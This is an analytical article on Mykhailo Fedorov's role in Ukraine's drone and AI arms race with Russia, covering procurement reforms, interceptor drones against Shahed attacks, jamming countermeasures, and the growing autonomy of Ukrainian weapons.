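# Mykhailo Fedorov on the drone and AI arms race with Russia

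## Fedorov's career and his account of a technology race

Mykhailo Fedorov (born 1991) is a Ukrainian politician who oversaw the growth of Ukraine's drone forces as digital minister and then served as defence minister for six months of 2026. He once ran a digital marketing company, and in 2019 he managed the online side of Volodymyr Zelenskyy's presidential campaign, according to PBS's *Tech innovator and old guard general are focus of Ukraine's political crisis*. That August, at twenty-eight, he became minister of digital transformation. His first projects were civilian, mainly Diia, an app that gives Ukrainians official documents and public services on their phones. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, his ministry began working on weapons. It worked on the Army of Drones, a programme to buy drones and train pilots, and on Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster,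 which funds, tests and helps field private firms' products.

Parliament appointed Fedorov defence minister on 14 January 2026, and Zelenskyy dismissed him on 15 July. Zelenskyy said he did so because Fedorov and the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, could not work together and because problems at the front and with mobilisation remained unsolved (Balachuk, 2026, *Zelenskyy explains why he decided to replace Fedorov*). Protesters then gathered daily in Kyiv and other cities to demand Fedorov's return and Syrskyi's removal. On 21 July Zelenskyy replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi (Arhirova, 2026, *Ukraine's Zelenskyy fires his army chief after protests and names a replacement*). Yevhenii Khmara took over the defence ministry. Fedorov now builds defence technology privately and advises Italy's defence minister.

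### The argument

In Fedorov's account, Russia has more people, shells and conventional firepower, and neither side can control the sky over a front that he put at 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine therefore has to field weapons Russia is not ready for. The best-known example is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, usually to crash into a target. Russia then studies each new weapon, finds a countermeasure, and copies the weapon in larger numbers than Ukraine can build, so Ukraine can regain its advantage only with another invention. On this view, the length of the innovation cycle decides the war. The cycle runs from a new weapon's first use to the enemy's countermeasure or copy.

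He put the point most sharply in Rome on 11 July 2025, in an interview published as RBC-Ukraine's *Drones on the battlefield should be controlled from any city* (2025). The interviewer described how each side responds to the other. Russia launches Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that it builds in large numbers under the name Geran. Ukraine jams them with radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its pilot or its satellite navigation. Russia adds antennas that get round the jamming, Ukraine counters those, and Russia sends jet-powered drones. Fedorov agreed that this was exactly how it went. He said that stopping "even for a day or a week" risked "falling behind Russia for good".

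The Shahed example fits awkwardly with the theory, because Russia moves first every time and Ukraine responds. Asked whether Ukraine was keeping up, Fedorov said that it was in some areas but not yet in others, and he credited Russia with reaching fibre-optic drones first. He was milder about Russian copying than Ukraine's generals were. He said Ukraine had always been strong at the tactical level, so the Russians were "trying to hack our tactical advantage".

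As a hypothetical example, suppose Russia needs four months to match a new Ukrainian weapon and Ukraine fields one every six months. Ukraine then has an edge for four months out of six. If it fields one every four months, it always has an edge. But if Russia learns to match each weapon in two months, Ukraine has an edge only half the time, even though it hasn't slowed down. Ukraine therefore loses some of its advantage if it pauses or if Russia gets better at learning. This logic does not show that a pause would set Ukraine back "for good", however. A week's delay sets it back a week, unless delays compound in some way that Fedorov did not spell out.

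His later statements still treated speed as a way to stay ahead of Russia, but gave equal weight to saving soldiers' lives. At a press conference on 16 July 2026, the day after his dismissal, he argued for beating Russia "asymmetrically, with minimal losses", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky rejected push to fire Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, Fedorov reveals* (2026).

### How he tried to gain speed

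Brave1 was the first instrument. Its staff set a technical problem, look for firms with a solution, give them grants, test the results at proving grounds and at the front, and help scale up what works. By July 2025 it had handed out more than 2.2 billion hryvnias, about $53 million, and a presidential decree had assigned 300 soldiers to work with it. Fedorov called it Ukraine's largest angel investor in defence technology. That description probably fits its size too, which is small next to state procurement. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), the state signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026 alone, roughly 150 times what Brave1 had given out by July 2025. Brave1's grants pay for prototypes and trials, while the ordinary budget pays for mass production.

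The second instrument rewards drone units by results. A unit uploads evidence of its strikes, several dozen verifiers check it, and the unit earns "e-points", which it spends on drones, jamming equipment or other gear in an online market. The state pays the manufacturer and handles delivery. By December 2025 units had bought 160 ground robots of one type this way, as Rozouvan (2026) noted in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes*. Fedorov valued the data from the uploads at least as highly as the incentive, because it gave his ministry a running record of what units hit, at what range, how many of the targets they found they then struck, and where they lacked radar cover. A manufacturer whose product fails at the front can lose its customers within weeks, without any committee decision. The drawback is that units will tend to pursue the targets that earn points.

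DOT-Chain Defence is a separate marketplace, where combat units pay with budget money instead of points. On 26 May 2026 Fedorov announced that the military had received 485,000 drones and other items through it that year, worth 31.4 billion hryvnias (about $700 million). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026) gives the same figures. The ministry's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026) adds that items in stock arrive in nine days on average.

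The numbers match, but the 485,000 includes electronic warfare sets and other equipment, so it is not a count of drones. The sum is about a tenth of the value of the half-year's drone contracts, though the two totals cover slightly different periods and goods, and the ministry itself describes the marketplace as a supplement to central procurement. The marketplace opened in the summer of 2025 under Denys Shmyhal, Fedorov's predecessor as defence minister, and Ukrinform's *DOT-Chain Defence delivers 5,600 drones to frontline in just one month* gives an idea of how small it was at first. It grew quickly under Fedorov. The ministry counted 500,000 items in the first seven months, in *Combat brigades received 500,000 items* (2026), and more than 1.2 million in the first year, a total that Censor.NET reported in *Military receives over million drones through DOT-Chain Defence in year*. More than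 half of the year's deliveries therefore came in its last five months. These figures measure how fast equipment is delivered and are weaker evidence of how fast it improves.

The fast-track rule of April 2026 was aimed more directly at new products. The cabinet adopted it on 10 April as Resolution No. 489, and it took effect on 14 April as a two-year experiment in buying innovative weapons more quickly. The rule is in tension with another of Fedorov's reforms, the move to open tenders, which he credited with cutting the price of artillery shells by about 16 per cent. Tenders work well for a shell that several factories can make, but much less well for a weapon that only one firm has built and that may be obsolete within months. The move to tenders was still on Fedorov's list of unfinished work when he left office, according to *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government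 shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026).

### Who copies whom

The best support for the copying claim comes from Syrskyi. On 11 September 2025 he wrote that Russia was adopting Ukrainian technology, particularly in interceptor drones, which are cheap drones that destroy other drones in flight. He called the contest a "direct technological race" that would favour whoever stayed ahead, as Zadorozhnyy reported in the Kyiv Independent's original story, *Russia copying Kyiv's drone technology as 'direct technological race' accelerates*. Romanenko's *Russia is copying Ukrainian interceptor drones and extending UAV range* (2025) gives a fuller text, which says the enemy was copying "as usual". Syrskyi later said that Russia had fielded its own interceptors and was making more of them, according to UNN's *Syrskyi*. He was relying on Ukrainian military intelligence, which has reasons to describe Russian engineers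 as copyists, but the case fits the theory well because the Ukrainian invention was followed by a Russian version and then by Russian mass production.

It is less clear who leads in FPV drones. Andriy Biletsky, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, told a conference in Kyiv in September 2025 that Ukraine had led from 2022 to 2024, with constant drone surveillance of the front, heavy bomber drones, FPVs and radar-guided interceptors. He said Russia had followed and by 2025 had more FPV drones than Ukraine, according to UNN's *Andriy Biletsky* (2025). Four months later, Syrskyi said Ukraine still led in the number of FPV drones it used, according to Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. Both claims may be true, since one side can have more drones while the other uses more, or the balance may have shifted over the winter.

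Biletsky also attributed the loss of the lead to the state's failure to scale up inventions that came from individual units, a reason Fedorov's version tends to leave out. If so, Russia only had to be better organised than the Ukrainian government, without having to be quick. Fedorov was already the minister in that government most closely concerned with drones.

The most visible thing Russia has copied is a separate branch of the military for drones. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, and Russia has since built its own. Robert Brovdi, the Ukrainian branch's commander, said in May 2026 that the Russian force had grown from 86,000 people at New Year to 100,000 on 1 April and 114,000 by early May, with 168,000 planned by the end of the year. Buderatskyi and Protz (2026), in *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*, also report his warning that some of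 the figures might be false or inflated. The figures are at least consistent with each other, since the force grew by 28,000 in four months and eight more months at that pace would bring it to 170,000. Syrskyi's figures, in Balachuk's *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel* (2026), were 101,000 in April and a target of 165,500. Outside Ukraine's command, Parfonov (2026), in *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*, described a plan to recruit nearly 79,000 people, which is close to the gap between Brovdi's starting figure and Syrskyi's target.

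Brovdi called this "copying the existing franchise" of his own forces, in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). He did not think Russia would copy it well, because it could not command such a force remotely and centrally and officials would steal part of the money. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, had raised a related doubt around the start of 2025, in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*. Brovdi still expected the effort to bring more Russian drones to the front.

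The Shahed is an exception to this pattern, because Ukraine was the follower. Iran designed the drone, and Russia adopted and mass-produced it, launching almost 50,000 at Ukraine by the autumn of 2025, according to Pakhnyuk's *Russia launched almost 6,900 drones at Ukraine in September, Syrskyi says*. Ukraine quickly followed with its own long-range attack drones, which Fedorov called "our Shahed analogs" in the Rome interview, but they did not achieve Russia's results. Fedorov denied that they were much worse than the original. He attributed the difference to Russia's defences, which include aircraft, helicopters and a large stock of air defence missiles.

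Each side takes what works from the other. "Ukraine invents and Russia copies" is a fair description of FPV tactics, interceptors and the drone branch, but it is wrong for the war as a whole. Russia's Rubicon centre, an elite drone organisation, sends out teams to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, and in 2025 Fedorov named it as a reason to move those operators away from the front. In 2026 a Brave1 firm finished testing Ukraine's first guided aerial bomb, a type of weapon that Russia had been dropping on Ukrainian positions for years. Even Brovdi, who accuses the Russians of theft more loudly than anyone, acknowledged that they had experience of their own in certain areas. Russia's more reliable advantage is in mass-producing weapons once they have been developed.

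### When surprise runs out

Miro Sedlák, a Slovak defence researcher, built his argument on that last stage. In *Ukraine is in danger of losing its innovation edge over Russia*, written for the Atlantic Council a week after the dismissal, Sedlák (2026) pointed out that nobody had expected the naval drones Ukraine used against the Black Sea Fleet, and that Moscow was unprepared for Ukraine's long-range strike drones. Such surprises lead to countermeasures. He argued that once both sides can adapt quickly to each other, the cycle settles down, each side absorbs what the other does, and industrial depth begins to matter more than novelty. He cited Russia's drone force of 100,000, modelled on Ukraine's, as a sign that this was happening.

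His remedy is close to Fedorov's. Ukraine should test, field and replace its inventions faster than Russia can replicate them, and should not let successful methods harden into routines that Russia can predict. These are sensible proposals, but they don't offset Russia's industrial depth. If Russia now absorbs new weapons quickly, a faster Ukrainian cycle produces a series of shorter advantages, and each has to achieve enough to justify the effort before it expires. A factory that changes its product every few months also makes fewer of each, and a new weapon that reaches only a handful of brigades does little along 1,200 kilometres of front.

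Money already limited Ukraine more than ideas did. Zelenskyy said in June 2025 that Ukraine could make up to 8 million drones a year but lacked the financing. By January 2026, Russia was producing more than 400 long-range drones a day, according to Syrskyi. He has since listed the two countries' economic capacity as one of three areas of competition, along with technology and the quality and number of drone units, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*.

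In office, Fedorov pursued scale as well as speed. The drone contracts signed in the first half of 2026 were worth twice those of a year earlier. But the most lasting technical advantage of his tenure may have come from cutting off Russia's access to Starlink. In February 2026 he persuaded Elon Musk to disable the satellite terminals that Russian forces were using, which damaged their communications and their control of drones. Russia could not copy a replacement in a few months. It has to build a satellite network, and Brovdi expected the Russian substitute to be much inferior. Denying Russia something it cannot make for itself looks like a better answer to its industrial depth than out-inventing it every quarter, though chances to do so are rare and this one depended on the owner of a foreign company.

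### The dispute with Syrskyi

Fedorov and Syrskyi sounded alike on the race, yet they fell out over it. The fullest explanation is in Jack Watling's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. Fedorov had audited the army's 120 brigades and concluded that about a sixth suffered disproportionately from poor leadership. He wanted to move their soldiers into better-led units, but Syrskyi set up three more brigades. The ministry then tried to give people and equipment to the units that were most inventive with technology. It found that the military leadership was sending personnel to an assault regiment known for infantry attacks with heavy casualties, and taking equipment away from the commanders Fedorov wanted to support.

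Watling attributes the disagreement to where innovation happens. Syrskyi thought that a ministry should concentrate on procurement, and he saw a power grab by officials who wanted to bypass the General Staff and direct individual units. Fedorov thought that procurement could not be separated from fighting when the fastest innovation was at the front. That view more or less followed from his theory, because if the cycle runs from a drone crew to a workshop and back, a general who moves the crew or takes its equipment breaks it, however quickly the ministry buys drones.

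Fedorov was blunter in public. On 16 July he said that he had asked Zelenskyy to replace both Syrskyi and the chief of the General Staff, that the president had refused, and that the military had then blocked his initiatives until Syrskyi issued an ultimatum. Drapatyi, who then commanded the Joint Forces and later succeeded Syrskyi, wrote that he knew Fedorov's account of resistance inside the system to be true.

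Syrskyi answered in a column on 20 July, denying any conflict and describing the disagreements as normal work, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi denies rift with Fedorov as Zelensky considers his dismissal* (2026). He replied to the charge that he did not want to fight with drones by saying that he had initiated the Unmanned Systems Forces and put Brovdi forward to lead them. In Censor.NET's summary, *Syrskyi on mobilisation reform*, he argued that drones cannot completely replace artillery, mortars, air defence and infantry, and that Ukraine loses land and lives when it tries to scale up gambles against a stronger enemy. He also said that only about 2,000 members of a million-strong army had signed Fedorov's new service contracts, and that the ministry had moved money from soldiers' pay into drones, leaving too little for wages in the second half of the year.

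The complaint about pay is the hardest to reject, because Fedorov himself had said that part of the payroll budget went to drones. Kullab (2026) reported in *Zelenskyy details rift with Ukraine's dismissed defense minister Fedorov* that in August Zelenskyy put the defence ministry's shortfall at $27 billion and blamed decisions that had brought spending forward from the second half of the year. Zelenskyy was defending an unpopular dismissal, and he did not say how much of the sum had gone on drones. Fedorov believed that a week's delay could be fatal, so he had good reason to spend early, but the shortfall had to be covered in the autumn, after he had left office.

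## Interceptor drones against Shahed attacks

In the year before his Rome interview of July 2025, Fedorov concentrated on interceptor drones. He told RBC-Ukraine that they were the most effective response to Shaheds at the time, but that focusing on them had left Ukraine behind Russia in fibre-optic drones, because it could not make breakthroughs in everything at once. Pilots control fibre-optic drones through a thin cable, so jamming cannot break the connection.

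Ukraine needed a cheap way to stop Shaheds because Russia was launching so many. Kyle Glen, a researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience, told Rushton (2026), in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, that the Ukrainian Air Force reported around 400 drones a month before launches began to climb in the summer of 2024. It reported nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

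### The cost of stopping a raid

A typical Ukrainian interceptor, such as the Sting made by Wild Hornets, costs about $2,300, according to Rushton. The prices for the Shahed and the Patriot missile are older and rougher. Most estimates for a propeller-driven Shahed built in Russia are between $20,000 and $50,000, and the US Army pays roughly $4 million for a PAC-3 MSE, the current Patriot missile. The table below is based on a price of $35,000 per Shahed and a raid of 500 drones, with one interceptor or one missile fired at each drone.

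| Weapon | Price of one | Price of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shahed | about $35,000 | $17.5 million |
| Interceptor drone | about $2,300 | $1.15 million |
| Patriot missile | about $4 million | $2 billion |

Defenders often need more than one shot to bring down a drone. Firing two Patriot missiles at each one would double the cost to $4 billion. Using five interceptor drones per Shahed would cost $5.75 million, a third of what Russia spent on the raid. Ukraine could use 15 on every Shahed and still spend less than Russia did.

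These cost comparisons leave out radars, crews and vehicles, which Ukraine needs in large numbers because interceptor drones have a short range. They also leave out the damage a Shahed would have done, and a $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station. A better reason to spare the Patriots is that they are scarce and Ukraine needs them against ballistic missiles. From September to November 2026, its air defences stopped only 26, or 8 per cent, of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

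### How an interception works and where it fails

First, radar or another sensor has to detect the Shahed, and a low-flying drone can pass through gaps in coverage. An officer then assigns the target to a crew within reach. A large raid can overwhelm this stage, because each interceptor normally occupies a trained pilot for the whole flight. A unit with a hundred interceptors and four pilots can chase only four Shaheds at a time.

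The crew also has to launch early enough. The first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). If radar detects one 30 kilometres away, the crew has almost ten minutes before it arrives, but only four and a half if the drone flies at 400 km/h. Mobile fire groups, which shoot at passing drones from vehicles, have about a minute to react, and faster drones can cut that to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*).

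An interceptor that flies at 300 km/h and starts five kilometres behind a 185 km/h Shahed catches it in less than three minutes. The same interceptor can't catch a jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h from behind. It can only reach the drone from ahead, and it gets one brief chance to hit it.

The pilot has to see the target through the interceptor's camera in the final seconds. At night this requires a thermal camera, and thick cloud can hide the target even from a thermal camera. In the Rome interview, Fedorov said manufacturers were still working on the problems of cloudy weather and jet-powered drones.

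On 8 June 2026, after a combat test in the Kharkiv region, Fedorov announced an interceptor drone that partly addresses the shortage of pilots. According to InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026), the operator watches targets on a screen, picks one and clicks once. The interceptor then takes off and flies to the Shahed, and onboard software recognises the target and steers into it. The manufacturer, a Brave1 participant, took the drone from prototype to combat in under a year.

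Fedorov said that the system automated 95 per cent of the process between launch and the destruction of the Shahed. It is unclear whether he was counting steps, time or something else, but the figure describes how much of the work software does, not how often interceptors hit their targets. It excludes detection, which happens before launch, and a person still chooses the target. Fedorov backed the announcement with a video of a shoot-down, which shows that the system can work but not how often it does. If the system is reliable, one operator should be able to handle more targets, but it would not fix gaps in radar coverage or help against targets that are too fast to catch.

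### The goal of stopping 95 per cent

Soon after becoming defence minister in early 2026, Fedorov set a target of intercepting at least 95 per cent of incoming missiles and drones. At a Brave1 event on 1 July, two weeks before his dismissal, he said that Ukrainian forces had shot down 95 per cent of the drones in the latest attack on Kyiv and that the ministry planned to match that rate nationwide by the end of the year. Чиренко (2026) reported the speech in *Україна підвищила якість дронів-перехоплювачів і тестує лазерну ППО*.

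Raising the interception rate from 80 to 95 per cent cuts the number of drones that get through by three quarters, from 100 to 25 in an attack of 500. At the higher rate, Russia would have to launch 2,000 drones to get 100 through.

The goal looked close in the spring. The interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*), and Rushton puts the peak at about 95 per cent, around May.

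It is harder to say how much of this was due to interceptor drones. Fedorov said they had destroyed about 75 per cent of the strike drones in one recent mass attack, and almost 7,000 Shaheds and Gerberas, a cheaper Russian drone, in May alone. The May figure is hard to believe. If Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones that month and Ukraine stopped 95 per cent of them, about 7,100 were stopped in total, which leaves very few for guns, missiles, aircraft and jamming. Perhaps he included drones over the front that the launch total omits. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty.org.ua, gives a much lower figure of more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. The 75 per cent figure is more believable, but it comes from a single raid that Fedorov chose to mention.

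### Russia switches to jets

Interceptors were already facing more jet-powered Shaheds. Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi's count. In August the number passed 2,800, according to ZN.ua's *Росія масово запускає реактивні дрони, щоб перевантажити ППО України*, which cites the *Washington Post*. The article also says Russia could build up to 40,000 a year, or about 3,300 a month. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated production in August at around 3,000 a month.

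Estimates of the new drones' speed differ widely. The *Washington Post* gave about 400 km/h for the two main models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, while Mukhina reports that the newest may reach 1,000 km/h. In ZN.ua's *Слон у посудній крамниці*, a Ukrainian air defence officer called them four times as fast as the propeller-driven kind, which would mean roughly 740 km/h. He said they are also larger and so easier to spot, and that shoulder-fired missiles work against them but mobile fire groups do not. Even at 400 km/h, a jet drone outruns an interceptor built to chase the older Shaheds.

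Ukraine had plenty of warning about jet-powered strike drones. Syrskyi said on 4 June that Russia planned to raise the share of jets among its strike drones to 50 per cent. Oleksandr Shulman, in *Залізо, ротори й кабінетна глухота* (2026), points to confidential notes that military analysts wrote in May 2023, and accuses the political leadership and the former military command of overlooking the threat. Fedorov also knew about it, because when the interviewer in Rome asked about jets, he answered that companies were already working on them.

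That was a year before the summer of 2026. The firm behind the one-click system took less than a year to go from prototype to combat, so a comparable effort against jets might have been ready in time. Fedorov ran the digital ministry for the first half of that year and the defence ministry for the second, and he never commanded the air defences, so he shares the blame with others. But his theory was that Ukraine has to prepare its next weapon before Russia forces it to, and it had not prepared one against jets in any quantity.

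### Ukraine's answer

Khmara, Fedorov's successor, said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Has 4 Drone Killers for Jet-Powered Shaheds* that four interceptor designs capable of shooting down jet-powered Shaheds had been field-tested by the end of August. He called them potential interceptors. Engineers still had to refine them, and factories had to build thousands. On 22 September, Katola reported that one new model, the Sting S, was moving towards mass production after shooting down its first jet-powered drones.

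On 12 October, Fedorov, by then working privately, announced an interceptor he had developed with Pavlo Yelizarov, a former deputy commander of the Air Force, and a team of soldiers and engineers. He said it had shot down two Geran-5s on their way to Kyiv a month after development began, according to Texty.org.ua's *Новий український перехоплювач уже збиває реактивні дрони* (2026). The team next aimed to build an interceptor that finds and destroys drones without an operator.

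The evidence for the two kills, which Fedorov called confirmed, is his own social media post. KP.UA's *Федоров заявив, що створив новий дрон-перехоплювач, який уже збиває реактивні "шахеди"* also relies on it. The test crews belong to Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit that Yelizarov founded, so they were hardly independent of the developers. Two kills would show only that the interceptor can catch a jet-powered Shahed. Its hit rate, its price and the number the team can build matter more, and a month of development is too short to establish them.

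In November the two men turned to low-cost missiles for use against drones. Their company's plans include one with a range of up to 15 kilometres and a radar seeker, according to Militarnyi's *Former Defense Minister Fedorov and Lasar's Group Founder Launch Company* (2026). In principle this deals with two weaknesses of interceptor drones, since a missile is fast enough to catch a jet and radar works in darkness and cloud. The difficulty is cost, because interceptor drones were meant to replace missiles. The idea did not begin with the company, as Fedorov had said in July that about ten firms were testing cheap missiles against drones. The company's factories were running at only 30 per cent of capacity, which suggests that it lacked orders or money more than factory space.

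### What the defences stopped in the autumn

The interception rates measure progress better than these announcements, though they also come from the Ukrainian side. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives Zelenskyy's figure for September and the commander-in-chief's for early December. The General Staff published October's rates in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026). Its figures for the last full week of November are in *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026).

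| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped | All drones stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | – | – | Zelenskyy |
| October | 66% | 89% | 75% | General Staff |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% | 83% | General Staff |
| Early December | at least 80% | 95–100%, depending on weather | – | Drapatyi |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The October count covers only Shaheds, while the November count includes Gerberas and decoys, and also counts drones that jamming brought down or sent off course. Drapatyi's range for ordinary Shaheds is higher than anything the General Staff had measured in the previous two months, so it probably describes good nights.

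Still, the interception rate against jet Shaheds clearly improved, even as Russia launched more of them. Zelenskyy counted 2,730 in September, the General Staff's October percentages imply about 3,900, and there were 1,126 in the November week. The improvement roughly offset the increase, with about 1,230 jets getting through in September and 1,330 in October. In the November week, 255 got through, compared with roughly 70 drones of all other types, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. At that pace, about 1,100 jets would get through in a month. Ukrainian cities therefore had little relief, although the interception rate rose by more than twenty points. The United Nations' count of civilian deaths, which also includes those from missiles and bombs, was nearly twice as high in October as a year earlier.

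Interceptor drones cannot account for most of the recovery either. Drapatyi said on 6 December that F-16 fighters bring down 40 per cent of jet-powered drones. If he meant 40 per cent of those launched, the fighters account for half of the kills. He also said that the F-16s and MiGs were short of air-to-air missiles. Ukraine was again using scarce and expensive weapons against mass-produced drones, which interceptors had allowed it to stop doing in the spring.

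At the same meeting, Drapatyi said the military was still waiting for an inexpensive, mass-produced way to stop jets. Militarnyi's *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles* (2026) reports that six Ukrainian manufacturers were working on one and two had systems that were showing results, but it does not name them. Fedorov's deadline for reaching 95 per cent was then less than four weeks away. Jets made up almost six in ten of the drones launched, so Drapatyi's rates give an overall figure of about 87 per cent. Even if Ukraine stopped all the other drones, it would have to shoot down more than 91 per cent of the jets to reach the goal.

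## AI and drones that keep working under jamming

An FPV pilot needs two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and one carrying commands to it. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Radio signals weaken with roughly the square of distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from an equally powerful jammer on the vehicle it is about to hit, the jammer is 50 times closer, so its signal is about 2,500 times stronger at the drone. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Jammers can also drown out the satellite navigation that long-range drones use to find their way.

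### Software, cable and satellites

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target without needing the pilot's radio link. With one technique, pixel lock, the pilot marks a spot in the camera image and the software keeps the drone heading for it. In a September 2025 interview, Fedorov said his ministry was currently focused on guiding drones to their targets after the connection fails (Macaulay, 2025, *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*). Each drone needs an extra computer, though at least one Ukrainian firm keeps the price down by using off-the-shelf parts. The software does not help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has chosen a target, and it can lose the target behind smoke or trees.

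Similar software can replace satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone that costs $10,000 to $11,000, navigates this way when it loses the satellite signal, according to The Insider's *General AI*. The method works less well in fog or over snow and open water, where there is little to compare.

A fibre-optic drone sends and receives signals through a cable instead of by radio, so jamming doesn't affect it and its pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. But the drone has to carry a spool of cable, which uses up weight that could have gone to batteries or explosives. The cable can snag or break, and its length limits how far the pilot can stay from the target.

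Russia was the first to field these drones at scale. Macaulay found Ukraine "scrambling to catch up" in the autumn of 2025, when Fedorov ranked them second among his priorities, behind defence against Russian guided bombs. Fedorov would say only that Ukraine was testing several options. *Enter the killer robots*, Andrew Kramer's May 2026 New York Times profile of Fedorov, describes spools of the cable on show at a Ukrainian arms exhibition. Russia may not have built the first of these drones, but it mass-produced them without waiting for Ukraine to prove them, so Fedorov's account of Russian copying does not fit this case.

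Satellite and internet links mainly protect the pilot. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov wanted operators to be able to fly a battlefield drone from any city in Ukraine, out of reach of Russia's Rubicon teams. Hills and the horizon do not block a signal from overhead, but a satellite terminal is bulky for a small drone. If the terminal sits on the ground nearby, it must reach the drone by ordinary radio, which an enemy can jam. The pilot also depends on whoever owns the satellites.

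Both armies have depended on Elon Musk's Starlink. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Fedorov asked Musk on social media for ground stations, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active in Ukraine. Russian forces later obtained terminals too and used them until the cut-off in February 2026.

Some of the evidence that this hurt Russia comes from Russians. Dubenko (2026) reports in *What’re Russians Saying About Fedorov’s Dismissal in Ukraine?* that when Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July, the Kremlin called him irrelevant, but pro-war Russian channels welcomed the news and admitted his Starlink policy had done damage. These channels had no reason to flatter a Ukrainian minister, though they may exaggerate setbacks to embarrass their own commanders. Some appealed to Musk to restore the service, which suggests Russia still lacked a good substitute five months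 later.

Ukraine faces the same risk. Its ground robots are remote-controlled, usually over Starlink (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). Software that runs on the machine works without a radio link or a foreign owner's continuing consent, which gives Ukraine a second reason to want autonomy.

### How much the software decides

Autonomy is the share of a drone's task, from launch to strike, that software does without a person. Ukraine has examples at every level.

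| What the software does | Ukrainian example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spots targets for a person | Video analysis in Delta, the military's shared map and command system | In use |
| Finishes an attack that a person chose | Terminal guidance, the one-click interceptor | In use; interceptor combat-tested in June 2026 |
| Coordinates several drones | Swarm software from the firm Swarmer | In combat use since 2024 |
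| Selects targets itself | A drone tested in occupied Crimea | Tested, not mass-produced by July 2026 |

Most of the activity is at the first two levels. Kramer wrote in May that AI in Ukrainian weapons was "still in its infancy" and was most useful for recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest. The one-click interceptor went further a month later, but it attacks other drones, which are much easier to spot against the sky than a tank is among trees.

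Swarms are harder to place on the scale because coordinating drones and choosing targets are separate tasks. Ten drones can divide up a list of targets that an officer has approved, or search for targets themselves. Fedorov named swarms first among his three favourite AI innovations and valued the time they save. According to Macaulay, analysts had told the *Wall Street Journal* that Ukraine was the first country known to use swarms routinely in combat.

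Jamming can also change a weapon's level of autonomy in mid-flight. The Hornet, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, ranks possible targets and prompts its operator to confirm one. If it loses contact, it selects a target and attacks on its own, according to The Insider. The Straits Times opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) describes the Hornet strikes around Mariupol in June as running entirely without human intervention. The two accounts agree only if the drones had lost contact with their operators, and neither gives the number of strikes made without an operator's confirmation.

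Fedorov himself confirmed that Ukraine had tested a weapon at the highest level. After his dismissal he told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, about strikes in Crimea with a drone that chooses its targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. An earlier test near Bakhmut, in 2024, may have been the first in which such drones killed soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten of them flew into an area with no video link, and that crews who inspected it afterwards found they had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His statements are the only evidence, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*

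The same article says that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but it also says that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with the Crimea strikes or with a Hornet that continues after losing contact. The ministry may exempt tests, or it may count an operator's decisions before launch as verification. If it counts those decisions, the rule would allow much of what critics of these weapons want to ban.

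### What Fedorov built

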